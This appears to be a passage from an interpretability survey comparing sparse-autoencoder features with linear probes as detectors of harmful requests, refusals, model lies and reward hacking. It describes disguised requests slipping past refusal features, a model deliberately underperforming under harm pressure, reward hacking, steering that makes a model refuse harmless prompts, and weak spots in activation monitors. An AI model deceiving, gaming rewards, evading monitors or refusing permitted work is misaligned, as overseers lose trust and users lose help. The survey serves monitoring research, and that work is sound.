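*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar split, with one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to tie the two directions together.

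### From harm features to refusal features

These two directions are averages over many prompts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the same separation among individual SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They thought feature descriptions "can be unfaithful", so they chose features by their estimated effect on refusal and read the descriptions afterwards. They considered features with directions similar to the refusal direction, and measured effect using the probability of "I", a common first word of a refusal.

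Yeo and colleagues listed 20 features for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list. The researchers interpreted these shared features as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Changing the shared features affected refusals more than changing the category-specific ones did, even within the category the specific ones came from.

To find out whether the harm features feed into the refusal features, the team lowered the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. With $A$ for the refusal features' activation before the change and $A'$ for their activation after it, the suppression rate is

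$$\frac{A - A'}{A}$$

A fall from 10 to 5, for example, gives a rate of 0.5.

| Model | Features lowered | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The random control sets were probably a weaker test than their size suggests. Each was 100 times as large as the harm set, but the team changed features by scaling them, which leaves inactive ones at zero. Gemma's harm sets had 13 features, so its random sets had 1,300. If one feature in a thousand is active on a typical token, scaling would have changed only about one of those 1,300. Still, scaling the harm features suppressed about half of the refusal features' activation in both models, so the harm features very likely lie upstream.

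The labels are less certain than the order. A feature that detects harmful requests of every kind would also appear on all seven lists, and Yeo and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal feature. They couldn't use their prompts to distinguish such a feature from a real refusal feature, because the prompts were all harmful and the models refused most of them. They would also have counted a feature missing from just one list as a harm feature, even if it mainly produced refusals.

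In the same measurements, the refusal features were most active on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. Ordinary web pages don't contain these tokens. Top examples drawn from web text are therefore a poor guide here, because they miss the place where the features matter most.

Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions that the models refused. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama. Llama's harm features were only 10% weaker on the successful disguises, so the model still represented most of the harm while it complied. A monitor that used Llama's harm features might have caught these requests, whereas the refusal features gave a much weaker signal. In Gemma the harm features were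 49% weaker, so the advantage of monitoring them instead of refusal features would be smaller.

### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also withhold help without openly refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm came before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%). These are early results, published in Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates*.

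Guessing between two options gives about 50% accuracy, so the overall results looked more like a failure to identify the right answer than a deliberate choice of the wrong one. But the model still contained the information, since a feature for correct answers fired more strongly on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases.

The problem lay in how the model used that information. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some normally pick out the correct option. Each head scores how well a "query" from the later token matches a "key" from each earlier token, and it copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. Under harm pressure, one refusal feature on the query side combined with harm-detection features on the key side to lower these scores. The heads then gave both options similar attention, and the wrong one often got slightly more.

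Goel and colleagues called this refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because it fires on conversations where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against it restored accuracy to 93%, recovering 44.9 of the 51.9 percentage points lost (87%). The model would still be guessing if steering had only damaged it, so this is unusually good evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour.

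The harm-detection feature behaved differently from the refusal feature. Turning it down on the correct answer didn't reliably undo the effect, although turning it up on the wrong answer brought accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread harm detection over more features and layers than refusal. A researcher who treated both as "harm" features would have expected them to respond to steering the same way.

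"Harm" would be too narrow a label for the "refuse and redirect" feature. The team found that it interacts similarly with a feature for users who list medical symptoms. These users intend no harm, but the model typically sends them to a doctor. "Refuse and redirect" may therefore represent redirecting users more generally, with harmful requests as the most common reason.

### Side effects of steering towards refusal

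If a feature only produces refusals, turning it up shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They collected features that were active while the model refused one harmful request, turned each one up on a sample of other prompts, and chose feature 22373, which increased refusals most consistently. The table shows the results at two steering strengths.

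| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the lower strength, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 35 points and refusals of harmful ones by 32, so steering didn't make the model better at distinguishing the two. The extra refusals don't show that the model represented harmless prompts as harmful, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model can refuse an instruction it internally represents as harmless.

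The loss of ability is more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model wasn't declining to do arithmetic. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, it became much more likely to choose option C than any other option.

Steering with a feature for Western philosophy could reduce the benchmark scores even more than steering with feature 22373. Much of the damage may therefore come from forcing any feature to a high value on every token. The results don't show that feature 22373 does more damage than equally strong steering with unrelated features, so the lower scores may not mean that it does much more than its label suggests.

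*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a random-feature control. It tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as running a crowdfunding campaign. Its method turns down features that support the harmful answer and turns up features that are active during refusals. The paper compared this method with an adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method.

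| Steering | Harmful answers | Refusals | Garbled output | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Unintended changes to other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' method | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |

The adapted method reduced harmful answers by 25 points while refusals fell slightly. Garbled text made up most of the difference, and harmless text that didn't refuse made up the rest. Counting only harmful answers would have seemed to confirm a "refusal" label. Refusals may have failed to rise partly because the model is a base model without chat training. It seldom refuses, so it may have only a weak refusal mechanism to amplify.

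REINS worked better, and its two parts had different effects. Turning down the harmful-answer features alone led mostly to harmless replies that weren't refusals. Turning up the refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. This fits the distinction between harm and refusal, though the harm features here help the model write harmful answers rather than detect harmful topics or requests. Ding and colleagues also report no overlap between the two sets of features in this model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their selection method penalises refusal features that are also active in harmful answers.

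The random features left MMLU-Pro accuracy unchanged, while REINS lowered it by 4.6 points. But changing the random features was a much gentler intervention, causing unintended changes in only 1% of other outputs, compared with 26.4% for REINS. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the harm and refusal features also support general knowledge. The control shows that changing a few arbitrary features doesn't produce refusals, but not whether the lost accuracy is specific to the features that REINS uses. Ding and colleagues avoided most of the loss by steering only on prompts that looked harmful, which is useful in practice but doesn't answer that question.

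### Refusing and sounding like a refusal

The choice of measure can also produce a wrong "refusal" label. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3 models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The test counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so a feature that only made the model apologise would get a perfect score.

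*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a small model's refusals with its wrong answers and broke its refusal direction down into SAE features for hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, the first person and apologies. Only one, feature 2191, produces the opening word that carries the causal effect.

An apology feature's top-activating examples would probably seem to support a "refusal" label, because models so often apologise when they decline. A researcher can check by testing the feature on replies that begin with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then answer the question in full, and on blunt refusals without an apology. If the feature fires on the sympathetic answers but not on the blunt refusals, it tracks the apology.

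## Comparison with simple linear probes

Someone who wants to catch harmful requests or lies can, with enough labelled examples, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept directly from a model's activations. They then don't need to find a feature with the right name. Because probes take little compute to train, they are the obvious standard for judging a safety feature as a detector.

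### How a linear probe works

A probe multiplies each number in the activation vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds an offset:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

A high score $s$ means the answer is probably a lie. The probe converts the score to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the weights are $(1.5, -1, 0.5)$, the offset is $-1$, and an answer's activations are $(2, 1, 0)$. The score is $3 - 1 + 0 - 1 = 1$, which gives a 73% probability of a lie. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the answer is a lie and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if it is honest. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average loss over all the labelled examples. A cruder version skips this training and sets $w$ to the average activations on lies minus the average on honest answers.

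Each SAE feature is in effect a linear probe whose negative scores become zero. The SAE learns the feature's weights by reconstructing activations from unlabelled text, whereas an ordinary probe learns its weights from labelled examples. Given enough of these examples, the probe should rarely do worse than the feature on text like its training data, because it could learn the feature's weights if no better ones existed. The feature has a better chance of outperforming the probe on unfamiliar text, because the probe may have learned quirks of its examples that don't carry over.

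Studies usually compare three detectors:

- **A single feature**, with its activation as the score.
- **A sparse probe**, which is a linear probe on the activations of a few features, often those that differ most between the two groups of examples. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes of this kind on neurons.
- **A dense probe**, which uses all the raw activations at a layer.

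Researchers mostly pick the single feature by how well it separates labelled examples rather than by its name. This can overstate how well picking a feature by its label would work. If the best feature in the dictionary fails on those examples, a feature picked by name would have failed too.

### Base rates

These studies report the AUC (written as AUROC in some of them). It compares random pairs of positive and negative examples, so it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means that a poor monitor can have an excellent AUC.

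The invented feature from earlier fired on 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, its AUC is about 0.995. The table shows how many of the answers it flags in a set of 100,000 are lies, at different rates of lying.

| How often the model lies | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
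| 1 answer in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

At one lie in 1,000 answers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% before even half of the alarms were right.

Small gaps near the top of the AUC scale can therefore matter a lot. With the same bell curves and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 catches about 98% of lies, while one with an AUC of 0.95 catches half.

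### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoder features and linear probes detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

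The design separates harmful requests from both refusals and harmful topics. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply, so a feature that tracks refusals would miss such prompts. The researchers also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so a feature that tracks harmful topics would wrongly flag those tasks.

The 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with four jailbreaks and two harmless tasks added. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words).

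| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | Didn't fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though close in some cases after extra SAE training |
| Sparse probe | Nearly perfect with enough features | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe | AUC 1.0 | AUC 0.999 |

According to the post's summary, a sparse probe needs about 20 features, but its results section reports that most of the gap closes with 5 or more. Either way, no single feature in these dictionaries matched "harmful request", whatever its label.

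Part of the problem was the original SAEs' training text, which was web text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's replies. Training the SAEs further on real chats closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Changing the details of that extra training, or adding the probe's training prompts to the data, made little difference.

The SAE had also lost some of the information. When Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 after the chat training). The resulting AUC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts is still high, but under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor allowed 1% false alarms would catch about half of the harmful requests instead of nearly all of them.

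SAE features did help by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. That also helped their dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. Someone who searched for a "harmless request" feature by contrasting the original two sets could easily have given that label to the question-mark feature.

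### Hard conditions and wrong labels

One dataset gives only weak support for a conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks including identifying front-page headlines, an athlete's sport and machine-written text. Most of its results are for Gemma 2 9B.

In "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?", Kantamneni et al. tested whether SAE probes add anything to conventional methods. For each task, they trained five types of conventional classifier and several sparse probes on up to 128 features, picked the method that did best on validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection without the SAE probes. Choosing on validation data avoids crediting SAEs with wins that someone could find only by looking at the test results.

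With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAE features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. For flipped labels, the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because bad validation data can't be used to choose a method. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, logistic regression usually did better.

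One failure on unfamiliar text clearly involved a context-bound feature. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anyone who checked the label against English examples would have found it nearly perfect. A "deception" feature could fail in the same way when a model switches from English to computer code.

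Even features that detected a concept well sometimes had wrong descriptions. A feature with an AUC of 0.989 for Italian places had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". One guess is that the explainer saw mostly Italian surnames in academic text. Other features scored fairly well for irrelevant reasons. One separated machine-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues traced this to the data, where machine-written passages more often ended in a full stop.

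In one case, the feature may have been more accurate than the labels used to test it. A feature that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences scored only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard test of grammar. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with CoLA's labels on 25%. The feature and the probes matched the models' votes about equally well across all 1,000 sentences. On the sentences where the votes contradicted CoLA, the feature did considerably better than a dense probe trained on CoLA's labels, presumably because the feature wasn't trained on the labelling errors.

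Labels for deception are much harder to get right than labels for grammar. In Luikham's study of spontaneous lies, the labels came from a language model judge that sometimes disagreed with a human. A probe trained on such labels can learn the judge's errors, and a test that uses the same judge will count those errors as correct.

Some results favour SAE probes. An earlier Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found that they had a slight advantage when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports a similar result. Kantamneni and colleagues think such wins may depend on a weak baseline. A feature's highest activation is meaningful, but the highest value of a single raw activation dimension usually isn't, so using maximums puts a probe on raw activations at a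 disadvantage. In their own tests, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when they could use the whole prompt and the baselines couldn't, and on 8.7% when the baselines could too, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

### Detecting lies

A model's own lies are harder to detect than harmful prompts, and dense probes perform much worse on them. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. In July 2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench* reported a smaller gap between the two kinds of probe.

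The study trained detectors on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive answers and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The lies in the training set included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The study compared detectors that used the raw activations at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B with detectors that used all 131,072 SAE features at that layer, rather than a chosen few. The table gives the AUC for logistic regression, and a ceiling, which is the score reached by detectors trained on half of a test set and tested on the other half.

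| The lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under harm pressure | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge under harm pressure | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

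Equal scores near 0.5 are very weak evidence about SAEs, because any two detectors that don't work would also score about the same. The ceilings are better evidence that the SAE kept most of whatever separates lies from honest answers. But they don't prove there is a lie signal, because a detector trained within one test set can learn that set's quirks.

The paper names harm pressure as the main exception, where SAE features improved some detectors, but its figures barely support this. Averaged over all seven types of detector, the AUC for wrong choices was 0.51 with either raw activations or SAE features. For denied knowledge, it was 0.46 with raw activations and 0.42 with features. The few clear gains were in the share of lies caught at a fixed threshold, which can rise just because a detector flags more answers.

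At an AUC of 0.35, the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies. The paper suggests that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. The detector may instead have learned something that happened to accompany the lies in its training data, such as a willingness to give details. Scores also vary by layer. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the same type of probe scored 0.64 on harm-pressure choices at an early layer and 0.31 at a later one.

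Probes are nearly a gold standard for detecting harmful requests, but not for detecting deception. If a labelled feature doesn't activate on a lie and a probe trained in another setting also misses it, the feature may be no worse than the probe.

### Choosing a detector by its description

All these SAE probes use labelled examples to choose or weight their features. A researcher can pick a "deception" feature from a feature browser without labelled examples, so that method should be compared with another that needs no training examples.

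Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

Names and top examples therefore contain information about what a unit detects, at least for harmful text. They are most useful before anyone has collected examples of the problem. Once a developer has a few hundred good examples, a trained probe is the better default for a monitor. The result may not carry over fully to SAE features, which are prone to absorption. Harmful text is also easier to detect than lying, because the harm is usually visible in the words.

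The selection method also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Auditing is a more natural use for descriptions than detection, because an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong can't label examples of it.

### Probes for reward hacking

Developers are now turning to probes to detect reward hacking, which looks a lot like deception. A model reward hacks when it satisfies a task's test or score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. False alarms are a minor problem at these rates, because the detector whose alarms were right 8% of the time at one lie in 1,000 would be right 99% of the time or more.

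Goodfire built a direction by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check whether the direction represented a real concept or a spurious cue, the team looked at the web text that activated it most strongly. One passage is about manufacturers that design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another is about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

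This is the same method used to name SAE features, and it has the same weakness, because both passages are about cheating. Bolukbasi and colleagues even found clear themes along random directions in BERT. A match is better evidence here than it would be for an unnamed feature, because Goodfire had a prediction before looking, whereas Bolukbasi's readers could accept any theme. The more important evidence comes from the models' behaviour. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning.

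A probe is sometimes unnecessary. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a bug planted in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but simple checks of the output, such as string matching, did just as well. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment doesn't cover cheating that leaves no trace in the answer.

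Those harder cases may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to improve monitors that read activations. If the text offers no clue, nobody can check a monitor's alarms by reading the transcript, so a wrong label will be much harder to notice.

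Probes and SAEs can also be combined. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trains linear classifiers on SAE features to estimate reward hacking token by token. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* argues that a monitor for agents that act over many steps needs to consider the agent's situation as well as activation scores.

### What does the contest measure?

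After the DeepMind result, researchers disagreed about whether losing to a probe counts against SAEs. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both that study and the 113-dataset study, would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes. But he argued that a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs are bad. He also stressed that the probing result was only one of several reasons his team gave SAE research a lower priority, along with failures on other tasks and known flaws such as absorption.

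Samuel Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. They might not, even if an SAE had found every concept the model uses, so a negative result would be evidence about interpretability in general rather than about SAEs.

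A small calculation supports his point. Suppose harmful intent, as the benchmark defines it, depends on 200 concepts that contribute equally and independently to the score, and a perfect SAE dictionary has one feature for each. A sparse probe with 20 features then captures a tenth of the variation in that score, while a dense probe can capture all of it. The sparse probe does much worse even though the SAE has no errors.

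Another participant in the discussion suggested that a model may have its own concept of harm, similar but not identical to the benchmark's, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. A feature that matched the model's concept perfectly would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition, even though it would better predict what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing features on the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of on human labels. This would be a fairer test of the SAE, but it wouldn't show whether "harmful intent" is the right name, because a feature that predicts refusals well may just be a refusal feature.

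Marks prefers a different test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep and which to discard. His team had earlier done this with a classifier of short biographies that had learned gender as a false cue. They removed its gender features without any labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the task easier than he had thought, but maintains that the approach could help where no dataset can separate the true signal from the false one. One such case is a model that outputs what it predicts people will believe rather than what it represents as true, since the two produce the same text whenever people are right.

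Nanda's argument is stronger about labels than about SAEs. People will read a label such as "harmful intent" in its ordinary English sense. If the feature misses most requests that people would call harmful, the label is wrong for a monitor, even if the feature perfectly matches one of the model's own concepts. Marks is right that this isn't a reason to fault the SAE.

### What losing to a probe shows about a label

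When a dense probe detects a model's lies and a "deception" feature doesn't, the activations contain something that separates the lies from the honest answers, and the feature is a poor lie detector in that setting. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the feature tracks a topic, works only in one language, or covers one part of a concept that the SAE has split among many features.

The lies that the probe catches and the feature misses can show why the feature falls short. Suppose a test has 1,000 lies, of which the probe catches 950 and the feature 400. A researcher can read a random sample of 50 that only the probe caught. If 45 are in French, the label should include "in English". If nearly all are false reports about test runs, while the feature catches lies in stories, the feature is context-bound and misses the lies that matter most for monitoring. If the missed lies have nothing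 obvious in common, feature splitting or absorption is more likely.

The probe needs the same scrutiny, because it may have outperformed the feature by learning a spurious cue. A commenter in the discussion with Marks recalls earlier tests in which linear probes were excellent classifiers but mostly fitted spurious correlations. If all the honest examples contain question marks and the lies don't, a probe can score 1.0 without detecting honesty and appear to outperform a real honesty feature. Adding question marks to the lies and removing them from the honest examples would expose this. A probe is at least as easy to mislabel as a feature, since its name usually comes straight from its training dataset.

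Doing worse than a probe at detection also doesn't show whether a feature influences behaviour. A direction can detect a behaviour well without being useful for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden, harmful behaviours in 16 models by steering along a direction from a published method for detecting such behaviours. It worked no better than random directions. In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that probe directions built from a few examples were harder to interpret than SAE features and less effective for steering. A feature that is worse than a probe at detection may therefore still be better for changing what a model does, provided that steering tests support its label.
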